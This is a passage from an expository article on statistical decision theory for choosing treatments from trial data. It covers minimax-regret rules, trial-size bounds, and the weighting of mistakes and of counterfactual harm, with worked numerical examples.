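The melanoma paper set a stricter standard. The designers of the trial it examines had judged a 5-percentage-point difference in survival meaningful and had accepted a 17% chance of missing it. Manski and Tetenov multiply the two to get ε = 0.05 × 0.17 = 0.0085. Lymphedema lowers a patient's score by 0.2, so a surgical patient's score can range from −0.2 to 1, and its variance can reach 0.36 instead of 0.25. The standard error σ is then about √(0.61/n), and 0.17σ falls to 0.0085 at about 244 patients per arm. A direct search over the possible survival and lymphedema rates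 also gives 244.

### Several treatments

With J treatments the planner has J − 1 ways of going wrong. The 2015 paper proves two upper limits on the rule's maximum regret when every arm has n subjects:

additive bound: V(J − 1)/√(2en)

logarithmic bound: V√(ln J)/√n

The additive bound comes from applying the two-treatment argument to each inferior treatment and adding up the results. The rule can choose an inferior treatment only if it does at least as well in the sample as the best treatment, so each inferior treatment contributes at most 0.43V/√n. The bound is loose when there are many treatments, because the rule chooses only one of them but the sum counts the possible loss from each inferior treatment separately.

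The proof of the logarithmic bound starts from the loss itself. Whichever treatment the planner picks, the loss cannot exceed the amount by which the sample flattered that treatment relative to the best one. So it cannot exceed the largest such amount among all J treatments, counting the best treatment's as zero. Applying Hoeffding's exponential device to this maximum shows that its average is at most

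(ln J)/c + cV²/(4n)

for any positive c, and the best choice, c = 2√(n ln J)/V, gives the logarithmic bound. A version that keeps one step of the proof exact has no simple formula, but a computer can evaluate it easily and it is a little lower. To get any of the bounds, multiply the constant below by V/√n.

| Treatments | Additive bound | Logarithmic bound | Logarithmic bound, sharper version |
|---|---|---|---|
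| 2 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 1.05 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 1.29 | 1.18 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 1.72 | 1.27 | 1.20 |
| 7 | 2.57 | 1.40 | 1.35 |

The additive bound is tighter for two or three treatments and the logarithmic bound for four or more. For the hypertension trial, which compared seven drugs, the sharper logarithmic bound requires 81 patients per arm at ε = 0.15, while the additive bound requires 295.

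These limits are also far above the rule's actual maximum regret. Manski and Tetenov simulated trials with five arms of 300 patients each and a yes-or-no outcome, and estimated the maximum regret at 0.0153, compared with 0.069 from the sharper logarithmic bound. The highest regret they found occurred when one treatment was better than four equally bad ones. With two arms of 300, the maximum regret would be about 0.007, so adding three treatments roughly doubles it.

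### Equal arms

For a given total number of subjects, both bounds are lowest when every arm has the same number. With two treatments, the bound depends on the sum of 1/n for the two arms, and moving people from a large arm to a small one lowers the small arm's term by more than it raises the large arm's. Splitting 200 patients 100–100 makes the sum 0.020, while splitting them 150–50 makes it 0.027, which raises the bound by 15%.

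With more treatments, the bounds are highest in the state where the treatment with the fewest subjects is the best, because every relevant comparison then involves the smallest sample. A planner with no prior knowledge cannot rule out that state, so it helps to enlarge the smallest arm until it is as large as the others.

Moderate imbalance between arms raises maximum regret only slightly. The COVID-19 paper compares a trial with 300 patients in each of five arms to one with 500 on standard care and 250 on each new drug, the same proportions as a large British trial. Maximum regret is 0.0153 in the equal design and 0.0160 in the unequal one. *Minimax-regret treatment rules with many treatments* shows that the empirical success rule is minimax-regret optimal in large samples for any number of treatments, but in its finite-sample calculations the rule performs poorly when some treatments get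 a much larger share of the subjects than others.

### When the trial's own subjects count

All these sample sizes come from a setting in which the population is so large that what happens to the people in the trial hardly matters. For a rare disease they may be a large part of everyone who will ever be treated. Kawato and Sakaguchi (2026), in *How Much to Experiment?*, consider N people, of whom m enter a trial with two equal arms. The other N − m then get the winner. Half the subjects receive the worse treatment, so for an effect of size τ

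regret = mτ/2 + (N − m) × τ × (probability of error)

where regret is now a total over all N people. A larger trial makes the last factor smaller and the first term bigger.

Minimax regret is little help in choosing m. If the effect could be any size, the loss to the trial's own subjects has no limit, so maximum regret is infinite for every m. Bounding the effect makes it possible to recommend an m, but the recommendation depends heavily on the bound. In an example with 500 people, raising the bound from 1 to 10 cuts the recommended trial from 100 subjects to 24.

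Kawato and Sakaguchi ask instead which trial sizes are worse than some other size in every state, and under the bell-curve approximation they rule out every m above N/3. Adding one more subject gives that person a random treatment instead of the one that is probably better, but makes the choice for everyone outside the trial slightly more reliable. If the effect is tiny, this harm and benefit balance when a third of the population is in the trial. They balance sooner if the effect is larger, because a smaller trial is then already fairly reliable. Adding a subject beyond N/3 therefore always does more harm than good.

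For a disease with 300 patients, the ceiling on trial size is 100 subjects, or 50 per arm. Each of the other 200 patients then has a maximum regret of 0.017 if the outcome is yes-or-no. Any size below the ceiling can be best for some effect, so a third is the largest share one could justify, not a recommendation. With three or more treatments, the ceiling is higher than a third if outcomes vary equally under all of them, and there is no ceiling if the variances can differ at all.

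## When does no other rule do better in a sound experiment?

If the outcome is yes-or-no, the two arms have the same number of patients and the planner splits the population evenly after a tie, no other rule has a lower maximum regret than the empirical success rule, whatever the size of the trial. With six patients per arm, for example, the empirical success rule has a maximum regret of 0.0495.

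The statistician Paul Canner obtained this result in 1970. Schlag's *ELEVEN* (2006) proves that a close relative of the rule is optimal when outcomes can take any value between 0 and 1, and Stoye's *Minimax regret treatment choice with finite samples* (2009) derives exact minimax-regret rules for several kinds of experiment. The theorem assumes that any pair of success rates is possible and that the planner gives equal weight to recoveries lost by mistakenly adopting a treatment and those lost by mistakenly rejecting one.

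### The proof as a game

Finding a minimax-regret rule can be treated as a game in which the planner picks a rule to minimize regret and an opponent picks the state of nature to maximize it. If each choice is a best reply to the other, the planner's rule is minimax-regret.

Suppose the opponent tosses a fair coin to choose between two states. In one, B succeeds with probability (1 + τ)/2 and A with probability (1 − τ)/2. In the other, the rates are swapped.

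Now treat each patient as casting a vote. A patient who recovers votes for the treatment received, and a patient who doesn't votes for the other one. In both states, every patient votes for the better treatment with probability (1 + τ)/2, whichever arm the patient is in. If B is v votes ahead, the odds that B is better are

((1 + τ)/(1 − τ))^v

which exceed one whenever v is positive. The planner's best reply is therefore to choose the treatment with more votes, and this is true for every τ. After an even vote, all choices are equally good. With equal arms, the treatment with more votes is simply the one with more recoveries, so the empirical success rule is a best reply.

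We still have to check that the opponent has no better move against this rule. For a given gap between the success rates, the planner errs most often when the rates are equally far above and below one half, where outcomes vary most. The opponent then only has to choose the size of the gap. As in the bell-curve calculation, regret is highest at an intermediate gap. With six patients per arm, this happens at success rates of about 0.61 and 0.39, where the planner picks the worse treatment 23% of the time.

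No other rule has a maximum regret below 0.0495. If one did, its average regret over the opponent's two states would also be below 0.0495, and it would be a better reply to the coin toss than the empirical success rule, which is already a best reply.

Opocher mentions the common complaint that the worst case in a minimax argument is often a degenerate distribution that nobody expects to meet. The complaint is weak here, since success rates of 0.61 and 0.39 are quite ordinary. It is stronger when the planner can rule such rates out, for example because hardly anyone survives the disease. The proof then no longer applies, and a different rule may be optimal.

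The argument also depends on the planner caring about the average outcome. Guggenberger, Mehta and Pavlov (2023), in *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples*, studied planners who care about a quantile instead, such as the median. Suppose B cures 50.1% of patients and A cures 49%. The median outcome is a cure under B and a failure under A, which is the largest possible gap in medians, though a trial will hardly detect the difference in cure rates. With 100 patients per arm, a planner who follows the empirical success rule picks B about 56% of the time. Before the trial, a future patient's chance of a cure is therefore 49.6%, so the median outcome is a failure and regret is 1. Every possible rule has a regret of 1 in some state, so all rules have the same maximum regret, and minimax regret doesn't distinguish a careful rule from one that ignores the data.

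### Why eleven

Schlag's title refers to the eleven observations needed to keep maximum regret below 0.05. In his problem, the planner designs the experiment as well as the rule. One optimal design assigns each subject by a separate toss of a fair coin, and the planner then counts votes. Maximum regret is 0.055 with ten subjects and 0.0495 with eleven.

A sample of twelve subjects, in two arms of six, does no better than a sample of eleven. The twelfth vote changes the decision only if the first eleven split 6–5 and the twelfth goes to the trailing side, which produces a tie and moves half the population to the other treatment. This is exactly as likely to happen when the leading treatment is the better one as when it is the worse one, so the expected gains and losses cancel. The same holds whenever one subject is added to an odd-sized sample.

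### Outcomes between 0 and 1

Most welfare measures take more than two values. Schlag extended the result by random rounding, a device that Guggenberger and colleagues trace back to 1968. The planner rescales outcomes to run from 0 to 1, then randomly rounds each one to 0 or 1, with the rescaled outcome as the probability of a 1. For example, an exam mark of 70 out of 100 becomes a 1 with probability 0.7 and a 0 otherwise. The planner then applies the empirical success rule to the zeros and ones.

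Rounding leaves each treatment's average unchanged, and regret depends only on the averages and on how often the planner errs. The rule's regret in any state therefore equals its regret in a yes-or-no problem with the same averages, so its maximum regret is no higher than in yes-or-no problems. No rule can have a lower maximum, because yes-or-no outcomes are among the possibilities the planner has to allow for.

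In very small trials, comparing raw averages without rounding can do worse. Suppose that in the earlier trial, with one patient on each treatment and B working half the time, A always yields a benefit of 0.001 instead of nothing. Whenever B's patient fails, A has the higher raw average and everybody gets A, so regret is just under 0.25. With rounding, A's patient almost always counts as a 0, which restores the tie and cuts regret to about 0.125, the lowest maximum regret available with two patients. Rounding's advantage comes from ties and fades as the trial grows.

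Rounding throws away information. Suppose ten pupils on A all score 50 and ten pupils on B all score 55. After rounding, the planner chooses A about 41% of the time, so two planners with identical data could reach opposite decisions by luck. If marks have a standard deviation of 15, rounding raises it to about 50, and the planner would need about eleven times as many pupils to recover the lost precision. Few planners would accept that to improve a worst case in which every pupil scores 0 or 100. The rounded rule is more useful as a proof of how low maximum regret can go than as advice, and minimax-regret rules are often not unique anyway.

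### When the arms are unequal

With unequal arms, the treatment with more votes and the treatment with the higher average can differ. Stoye writes the score as

N₁(mean₁ − ½) − N₀(mean₀ − ½)

where N₁ and N₀ are the numbers of subjects on the two treatments. A positive score favours the first treatment, a negative score the second, and zero means an even split. The score is half the difference in votes.

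Suppose 6 of 10 patients recover on the first treatment and 55 of 100 on the second. The empirical success rule picks the first, with 60% against 55%. The score is 10 × 0.10 − 100 × 0.05 = −4, which favours the second. If each recovery counts as a vote for the treatment given and each failure as a vote for the other, the second treatment gets 55 + 4 = 59 votes and the first gets 6 + 45 = 51. Choosing the second makes sense if the planner believes that one success rate is above one half and the other is equally far below it. On that belief, 55 recoveries in 100 are stronger evidence for the second treatment than 6 in 10 are for the first.

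Manski's example against this rule is hard to dismiss. Of 1,000 people on one treatment, 550 succeed, and of 100 on the other, 99 succeed. Each success counts as a vote for the treatment the person received, and each failure as a vote for the other, so the treatment with the 55% success rate wins by 551 votes to 549.

The score is minimax-regret for a design in which coin tosses assign the treatments and the planner commits to the rule before seeing the tosses. A fair coin would essentially never split 1,100 people into 1,000 and 100, or 110 people into 100 and 10. The rule's choice after such a split has almost no effect on its maximum regret, so its optimality is no reason to follow it there. But with 20 subjects, a split of 13–7 or worse happens about a quarter of the time, and 9 successes in 13 would then beat 5 in 7 by votes but not by averages.

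In practice, arms of 10 and 100 mean that a researcher fixed the sizes in advance, so the imaginary opponent can exploit them. The average in the small arm is noisier, so the opponent does best to put most of the gap there. If the averages are roughly normal, the first treatment's success rate is ten times as far from one half as the second's in the least favourable states. The planner's best reply to those states is to compare the plain averages and so choose the treatment with 6 recoveries in 10. The empirical success rule therefore gives the more sensible answer in the case that looked like a counterexample to it.

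That reasoning is only approximate, and in small trials the approximation can be poor. Matthew Masten, in *Minimax-regret treatment rules with many treatments*, computed the maximum regret of several rules for yes-or-no outcomes when the arms are fixed. One of them pulls each average towards one half, and pulls harder when the arm is small, by replacing successes/N with

(successes + √N/2)/(N + √N)

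| Six subjects | Higher average | More votes | Higher adjusted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| 5 and 1 | 0.143 | 0.209 | 0.108 |

With one subject on each treatment, the empirical success rule has a maximum regret of 0.125. Adding four more subjects to one arm raises it. The problem arises when the treatment with one subject cures about 56% of people and the other cures about 11%. The single subject fails to recover 44% of the time, and then one recovery among the other five is enough for the planner to choose the worse treatment. The four extra subjects make such a recovery more likely.

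In this trial, the adjusted averages differ from the plain ones only in how they settle ties. If nobody recovers, the planner picks the treatment tried once, and if everybody recovers, the one tried five times. Settling ties this way lowers maximum regret by a quarter. Nobody has a formula for the optimal rule with fixed unequal arms. Equal arms would halve the empirical success rule's maximum regret here, and it would no longer matter which of these rules the planner used.

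### When the planner already knows the status quo

When a planner knows how well A works and tests only B, each candidate rule adopts B if the number of recoveries exceeds some threshold, keeps A if it falls short, and may divide the population if it equals the threshold. A higher threshold reduces the regret from mistakenly adopting B and raises the regret from mistakenly keeping A. The minimax-regret rule sets the threshold, and the share given B when recoveries equal it, so that the maximum regret from each mistake is the same.

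If A cures exactly half of patients, the cases where B is better and where B is worse are symmetric, and no rule has a lower maximum regret than the empirical success rule. With ten patients on B, the planner adopts B after six or more recoveries and splits the population between A and B after five, which gives a maximum regret of 0.027. Refusing B after five recoveries raises the maximum regret to at least 0.037.

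The symmetry disappears when A's cure rate is far from one half. If A cures 10% of patients, one recovery among ten patients on B is a tie, and the empirical success rule splits the population. Its maximum regret is 0.024 when B is better but only 0.012 when B is worse, because B can be worse by at most 10 percentage points, while a treatment that cures 20% will often produce no more than one recovery in ten. Balancing the two sides means giving B to about 78% of the population after a single recovery, which lowers maximum regret to 0.017. If A's known cure rate is 90%, the imbalance is reversed, and balancing the two sides means giving B to less than half the population after a tie. These differences shrink as the trial grows.

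### Large samples

Exact results require limits on the outcomes and simple experimental designs. In 2009, Keisuke Hirano and Jack Porter showed that a version of the empirical success rule is minimax-regret in large samples under much weaker conditions.

If B is better by a fixed amount, every sensible rule will almost certainly choose B as the sample grows, so the rules all look equally good. Hirano and Porter therefore let the effect shrink in proportion to the standard error. For example, if the effect is ten points in a trial of a hundred patients, it is one point in a trial of ten thousand. The choice is then equally hard at every sample size, and regret, measured in standard errors, approaches a limit.

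Under these conditions, a large trial is equivalent to a much simpler problem called the limit experiment. For two treatments, the planner in effect sees one draw from a normal distribution with unknown mean τ, the treatment effect, and known standard deviation σ, and must decide whether τ is positive. A theorem by the statistician Lucien Le Cam shows that any performance a sequence of rules approaches as trials grow can be matched by some rule in the limit experiment. So no sequence of rules can do better, as trials grow, than the best possible result in the limit experiment.

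The game against the opponent solves the limit experiment too. The opponent tosses a fair coin between effects of +0.75σ and −0.75σ, and the planner's best reply is to choose B if the draw is positive. Maximum regret is then the 0.17σ familiar from the bell-curve calculation, which turns out to be a floor that no rule can get under in large samples. (Hirano and Porter used the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the classical theorem on the best test between two precise hypotheses.)

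Their result allows unbounded outcomes, treatment groups of unequal size, and any data that would reveal the effect exactly if the sample were unlimited. But it requires the planner to use the most precise estimate of each treatment's welfare that the assumptions allow. This is the sample average if the planner assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. If the planner knows that outcomes follow a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak and heavy tails, the sample median is a better estimate of the mean. Its standard error is smaller by a factor of √2, so a planner who compares sample averages has a maximum regret about 41% higher than necessary. Planners rarely know the shape of the distribution, though, and one who is wrong about it could compare the wrong quantities.

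### Many treatments

With more than two treatments and equal arms, the empirical success rule has a stronger property than minimax regret. Among label-blind rules, it has the lowest regret in every state, not only in the worst one. A rule is label-blind if swapping the names of two treatments in the data swaps them in the decision. The property also requires that a better result in the sample always be relatively more likely under a better treatment, as with yes-or-no outcomes or normal outcomes of equal variance. Raghu Raj Bahadur, Leo Goodman and Erich Lehmann proved the result between 1950 and 1966, and Masten reproduces the proof.

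The minimax result follows because any rule can be made label-blind by relabelling the treatments at random, applying the rule, and then undoing the relabelling. This doesn't raise the rule's maximum regret, because every relabelled state was already possible. The empirical success rule does at least as well as the label-blind version in every state, so its maximum regret is no higher than the original rule's. A rule can therefore beat the empirical success rule in some state only by treating at least one treatment differently because of its name, for instance because it is the status quo.

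Chen and Guggenberger (2025), in *A Note on Minimax Regret Rules with Multiple Treatments in Finite Samples*, use the game and random rounding to derive the minimax result for any finite number of treatments. They also show that if subjects draw their treatments by lot, counting votes, which is optimal with two treatments, is not necessarily optimal with three or more.

Masten's calculations show that, surprisingly, assigning treatments at random can give lower maximum regret than putting equal numbers of subjects on each treatment. With three treatments and three subjects, one on each treatment, the lowest possible maximum regret is 0.210. If each subject instead draws one of the three treatments at random, the natural extension of the vote count achieves 0.186, even though it isn't the best rule for that design. The random draw may leave a treatment with no subjects, which most researchers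 would avoid. Masten's explanation is that committing to an allocation in advance helps the imagined opponent who picks the worst case. With two treatments and an even number of subjects, the two designs are equally good.

### Computing the optimal rule

When no formula exists, a computer can search for the optimal rule. With yes-or-no outcomes and ten patients on each of two treatments, there are 11 × 11 = 121 possible results, and a rule lists the share of future patients who get the first treatment after each one. Masten used general optimisation software to find the optimal rules for a few very small trials with arms of unequal size. Under these rules, adding a subject always lowered maximum regret, even in the larger arm, though sometimes by very little.

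The list grows quickly with the size of the trial, so more recent work uses the game. In 1951 Julia Robinson proved that a simple routine solves such a game. In each round, each player chooses the best reply to the average of the other's past choices, and over many rounds these averages approach an equilibrium. The optimum lies between the lowest regret that any rule achieves against the opponent's average choice and the maximum regret of the planner's average rule, so the computer can stop when these two numbers are close.

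Econometricians now use this method to approximate minimax-regret rules for trials with arms of unequal size, and random rounding extends the results to any bounded outcome. A computed rule may be one of several that do equally well in the worst case but lead to different treatment choices from the same data. The planner then needs another reason to choose among them, a problem Masten compares to the Bayesian's difficulty in choosing a prior.

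## What do equal weights on benefit and harm contribute?

The empirical success rule minimises maximum regret for a planner who gives a recovery lost by adopting the wrong treatment the same weight as one lost by refusing the right one. Many decision makers weigh benefit and harm unequally, but they apply the weights to different things. Surgeons trade survival against side effects, and a weight on side effects leaves the rule intact. Drug regulators want strong evidence before they approve anything new, and a weight on mistakes changes the lead that a new treatment needs. Physicians often hold that injuring a patient is worse than failing to cure one, and a weight on the patients whom a treatment harms can leave even a perfect trial inconclusive.

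### Weighing side effects

*Trial Size for Near-Optimal Choice Between Surveillance and Aggressive Treatment* gives a case of lymphedema a weight h relative to a death, so at h = 0.2, five cases are as bad as one death. In the earlier example, surgery raises survival by 5 percentage points but causes lymphedema in 30% of patients, so it is better if 0.05 > 0.30h, that is, if h is below one sixth. Planners with weights of 0.15 and 0.2 would choose different treatments even if they knew all the rates exactly, so a larger trial would not resolve their disagreement.

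Once the planner has chosen h, they apply the empirical success rule to the scores as they would to survival. A high h makes surgery less attractive, but the planner doesn't require stronger evidence to choose it. In large samples this rule is minimax-regret for the same reason as with survival alone. The exact small-sample result assumes both treatments have the same range of possible scores. Here a patient under observation scores 0 or 1, while a surgical patient can score −0.2, so some other rule may do slightly better in a small trial.

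Subtracting h from everybody with lymphedema implies that a patient who dies with it fares worse than one who dies without it. A planner who finds this odd can instead subtract h only from survivors with lymphedema. Average welfare then depends on how many patients both survive and have lymphedema, which the trial's records show because both outcomes are observed for the same patient on the same treatment.

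### Weighing mistakes

A planner can settle on a score and still consider one kind of mistake worse than the other. Tetenov (2012), in *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria*, studied a planner who knows how well the status quo works and has a finite sample on the new treatment. This planner computes a rule's maximum regret separately for mistaken adoption (over states where the new treatment is worse) and for mistaken rejection (over states where it is better), and picks the rule that minimises the larger of

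K × maximum regret from mistaken adoption

maximum regret from mistaken rejection

A K above one favours the status quo.

Suppose the estimated effect is normally distributed around the true effect with standard error σ. The planner then only has to consider threshold rules, which adopt the new treatment when the estimate exceeds some cutoff. Samuel Karlin and Herman Rubin showed in 1956 that for any other rule, there is a threshold rule that adopts the new treatment at least as often when it is better and no more often when it is worse.

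Let the threshold be t standard errors. If the new treatment is better by x standard errors, the planner refuses it with probability Φ(t − x), so

regret from mistaken rejection = σ × xΦ(t − x)

If it is worse by x standard errors, the planner adopts it with probability Φ(−t − x), so

regret from mistaken adoption = σ × xΦ(−t − x)

The two expressions differ only in the sign of t. Let G(t) be the highest value of xΦ(t − x) over all positive x. Maximum regret is then σG(t) for mistaken rejection and σG(−t) for mistaken adoption. As in the unweighted problem, the best threshold balances the two mistakes, now with K multiplying the regret from mistaken adoption:

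K × G(−t) = G(t)

K = G(t)/G(−t)

K depends on t but not on the standard error. If K is 1, then t is 0, and the planner adopts the new treatment whenever it leads at all, which is the empirical success rule. A one-sided significance test at the 5% level adopts the new treatment when its lead exceeds 1.645 standard errors. With t = 1.645, the expected loss from mistaken rejection is greatest when the new treatment is 1.46 standard errors better, and the planner then rejects it 57% of the time. The expected loss from mistaken adoption is greatest when the new treatment is 0.41 standard errors worse, and the planner then adopts it only 2% of the time. The loss per mistake is about 3.5 times as large in the first case and the mistake is about 29 times as likely, so K is about 102.

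| Weight K on mistaken adoption | Lead required, in standard errors | Level of the equivalent one-sided test | Maximum regret from mistaken adoption, in standard errors | Maximum regret from mistaken rejection, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 0.170 | 0.170 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 34% | 0.094 | 0.281 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 20% | 0.044 | 0.443 |
| 102 | 1.64 | 5% | 0.0082 | 0.837 |
| 970 | 2.33 | 1% | 0.0013 | 1.264 |

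A minimax-regret planner who uses a 5% test behaves as if one recovery lost by adopting a worse treatment mattered as much as 102 recoveries lost by refusing a better one. At the 1% level, the number is about 970. If the status quo is known to cure half of patients and a hundred patients try the new treatment, σ is 0.05. Under the empirical success rule, each kind of mistake then loses at most about 8.5 recoveries per thousand future patients. Under the 5% test, mistaken adoption loses at most 0.4 per thousand, and mistaken rejection loses up to 42.

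Textbooks often give a much smaller number because they assign a loss of K to every Type I error and a loss of 1 to every Type II error, whatever the size of the effect. The worst case for both errors is then a new treatment that is almost exactly as good as the old one. A 5% test adopts such a treatment 5% of the time and rejects it 95% of the time, so K is 95/5 = 19. For a 1% test, K is 99. Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, points out that when losses are proportional to the size of the effect, errors made when the effect is near zero become almost irrelevant, so a far larger K is needed to justify the same test.

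Loss aversion is the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains. A planner who counted losses three times as much as gains would use a 34% test, so loss aversion of ordinary strength is far too weak to explain the 5% convention. Tetenov notes that it also doesn't explain the structure of significance testing. A significance test first caps the probability of a Type I error and only then tries to avoid Type II errors, whereas a planner with any finite K trades one against the other.

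Planners with different values of K end up agreeing as the evidence accumulates, unless the two treatments are equally good. For yes-or-no outcomes in large samples, Opocher gives the required lead as t times √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the known success rate of the status quo. With p = 0.5, a planner with K = 102 requires a lead of 8.2 percentage points with a hundred patients and 0.8 points with ten thousand. *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026) applies the same weighting to a planner who can pay for a follow-up study. The minimax-regret planner with weight K collects more data only if the first result falls between two cutoffs, and then applies a single cutoff to decide.

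### Weighing the people a treatment harms

Regret from mistakenly adopting a treatment is the average loss across the population, whereas the maxim "first, do no harm" is about individuals. A treatment that is better on average may still harm some patients.

Suppose that in a huge and flawless trial, 60% of treated patients recover and 50% of untreated ones do. Each person belongs to one of four groups: those who recover either way, those who recover only if treated, those who recover only if untreated, and those who recover in neither case. The treatment helps the people who recover only if treated and harms the people who recover only if untreated. Everyone who recovers if treated either recovers both ways or benefits, and everyone who recovers if untreated either recovers both ways or is someone the treatment harms. Subtracting one from the other gives

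share helped − share harmed = 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1

The share of people who benefit minus the share harmed is the average treatment effect. The trial identifies this difference but not the two shares separately. People harmed by the treatment must be among the 40% who fail to recover on it, so the share harmed is at most 0.4 and may be zero.

| | Nobody harmed | Outcomes independent | As many harmed as possible |
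|---|---|---|---|
| Recover either way | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Recover only if treated | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Recover only if untreated | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Recover in neither case | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Value of treating, harm and benefit equal | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Value of treating, harm counts double | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 |

All three populations produce the same trial results, with recovery rates of 60% and 50%. A planner who weighs harm and benefit equally doesn't need to know which population is real. For a planner who counts harm double, the value of treating is 0.1 minus the share harmed, which could be anything from −0.3 to 0.1. Treating could therefore be better or worse than not treating, and enrolling more patients in the trial would not show which.

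If harm counts λ times as much as benefit, the value is 0.1 − (λ − 1) × share harmed. This is lowest when the share harmed is 0.4, where it is at least zero only if λ is at most 1.25. The treatment is therefore certain to be best only up to that weight. Stronger treatments allow more weight on harm. If 90% recovered when treated and 50% when untreated, the treatment could harm at most 10% of people and would remain the best choice for λ up to 5.

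Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, worked this out for decisions that can depend on a patient's characteristics. Utilities of this kind are called counterfactual because they depend on what would have happened under the treatment that the patient did not get. Leaving out the cost of treatment, the value of treating people with given characteristics is

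(weight on benefit) × (average effect) − (weight on harm − weight on benefit) × (share harmed)

With equal weights, the second term disappears. Otherwise the planner faces partial identification, even though the average effect is fully identified, and has to choose a criterion for making decisions under ambiguity.

In the example with harm counting double, a planner using the minimax-regret formula U/(U − L) treats 0.1/0.4 = 25% of people, while one who must treat everyone alike treats nobody. Ben-Michael and colleagues also consider planners who measure their largest possible loss against a fixed policy instead of the best one. If that policy is to treat nobody, the planner refuses the treatment because adopting it could lose 0.3, but if it is to treat everybody, the planner adopts the treatment because refusing it could lose 0.1. When they applied their method to right heart catheterisation,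 an invasive diagnostic procedure, the recommended decisions varied substantially with the weight on harm and the comparison policy.

#### Which weights can a trial handle?

Koch and Imai (2025) show in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* that data can rank treatments if and only if the loss is additive, assuming that treatment is as good as randomly assigned among people with the same observed characteristics. An additive loss is a sum of terms that each depend on the person's outcome under only one treatment. The average of each term therefore depends on a single success rate, which a trial identifies. Counting harm double makes the loss non-additive, because harm depends on two outcomes together. A person counts as harmed only if they would recover without the treatment but not with it.

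With two treatments, additive losses don't give the planner a new option. Suppose the planner deducts r points whenever the other treatment would have cured the patient. The number of treatments that would cure this patient (none, one or two) doesn't depend on the planner's choice, so deducting r for a cure forgone is equivalent to adding r for a cure achieved. The planner can therefore either use a utility that depends only on the outcomes that occur or accept that the data may not determine the answer.

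With three or more options, Koch and Imai show that an additive loss can lead to different choices from any ordinary loss. In their example, a judge can release an arrestee, release the person under supervision, or detain the person until trial. Suppose the loss is 1 for a new crime, 0.1 for supervision and 0.2 for detention, plus 0.2 for detaining someone who would have committed no crime if released. Under supervision 20% of arrestees commit a new crime, and under detention none do. The expected loss from supervision is then 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.30. If 30% of arrestees would commit no crime after release, the expected loss from detention is 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.26 and the judge detains. If 60% would commit no crime, it is 0.32 and the judge chooses supervision. The two cases differ only in the share of arrestees who would commit no crime if released, which is identified because some arrestees are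 released.

### Is it coherent to count harm more?

The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil think that unequal weights on benefit and harm can lead to absurd decisions. In their 2024 paper *Russian roulette*, a person has to play with a gun that has one bullet in either six or seven chambers. Anyone would switch from the six-chamber gun to the seven-chamber gun. Suppose the outcomes with the two guns are independent. Switching then saves the player's life with probability 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42, when only the six-chamber gun would have fired, and kills the player with probability 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42. If a death caused counts twice as much as a life saved, the value of switching is 6/42 − 10/42, which is negative, so these weights imply that the player should keep the more dangerous gun.

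Gelman and Mikhaeil suggest treating each person's outcome as a matter of chance. The planner first computes everybody's survival probability with each gun and only then asks who is worse off. Switching raises everybody's probability from 5/6 to 6/7, so it harms nobody. They contrast this with a snakebite for which the old antidote fails in the sixth of the population with a certain gene, and the new one fails in the seventh with a different, unrelated gene. The survival rates are the same as with the guns, but people with only the second gene would live with the old antidote and die with the new one, so a planner might reasonably hesitate to switch.

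Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply by applying the same numbers to a courtroom. Suppose 5/6 of arrestees released without conditions are not rearrested, compared with 6/7 of those given cash bail. A judge who prefers release despite the higher rearrest rate doesn't seem foolish, since bail burdens people who would have stayed out of trouble anyway. This defence is weaker than it looks, because subtracting more than 1/42 per arrestee for the burden of bail would also lead the judge to choose release, without any counterfactuals. Koch and colleagues themselves note that an ordinary utility with a deduction of this kind can favour the six-chamber gun.

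They also answer the charge that the weights violate the axioms of rational choice. One of these axioms is transitivity, which rules out preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Critics have shown that counterfactual comparisons can break it. Suppose there are three equally large groups of patients, and their health on a scale from 1 to 3 would be as follows:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
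| Treatment A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Treatment B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Treatment C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The planner considers losing two levels three times as bad as losing one. The third group loses two levels if the planner chooses B over A, while the other two groups lose one level each if the planner chooses A over B. The planner therefore prefers A to B and, by the same reasoning, B to C and C to A.

Koch and colleagues prove that the axioms hold if the planner ranks complete descriptions, which include what would have happened to each person under every treatment. The cycles appear only when the planner ranks treatments by realised outcomes and lets the value of each treatment depend on which alternatives are available. Koch and colleagues also object to Gelman and Mikhaeil's remedy of averaging over chance first. Under mild conditions, this leads to the same recommendations as some ordinary utility,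 so it removes the special concern for harm that motivated the exercise. In the roulette example, everyone has the same survival probability with a given gun, so one gun is better for all of them.

The theorem removes the worry about consistency, but the planner still faces a difficulty. Whether a treatment resembles the guns or the antidotes depends on whether chance or fixed traits determine recovery, and a trial comparing success rates can't distinguish the two. It's also possible that neither is right. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) discusses an old objection by the statistician Philip Dawid, who doubts that there is always a fact about what would have happened to a person under another treatment. If he is right, the share of people harmed may not be a definite number. A planner who weights benefit and harm equally can ignore this dispute.

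### Should the status quo get the benefit of the doubt?

Counting harm double favors whichever treatment is already in use. In the population with independent outcomes, the treatment helps 30% and harms 20%, so its value is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 and the planner refuses to introduce it. If the treatment were already the established practice, withdrawing it would help 20% and harm 30%, for a value of 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, and the planner would refuse to withdraw it. Two countries with the same patients and the same evidence would therefore keep different treatments if they had started with different ones. The weight K has a similar effect, since the planner has to label one treatment as new before applying the weight.

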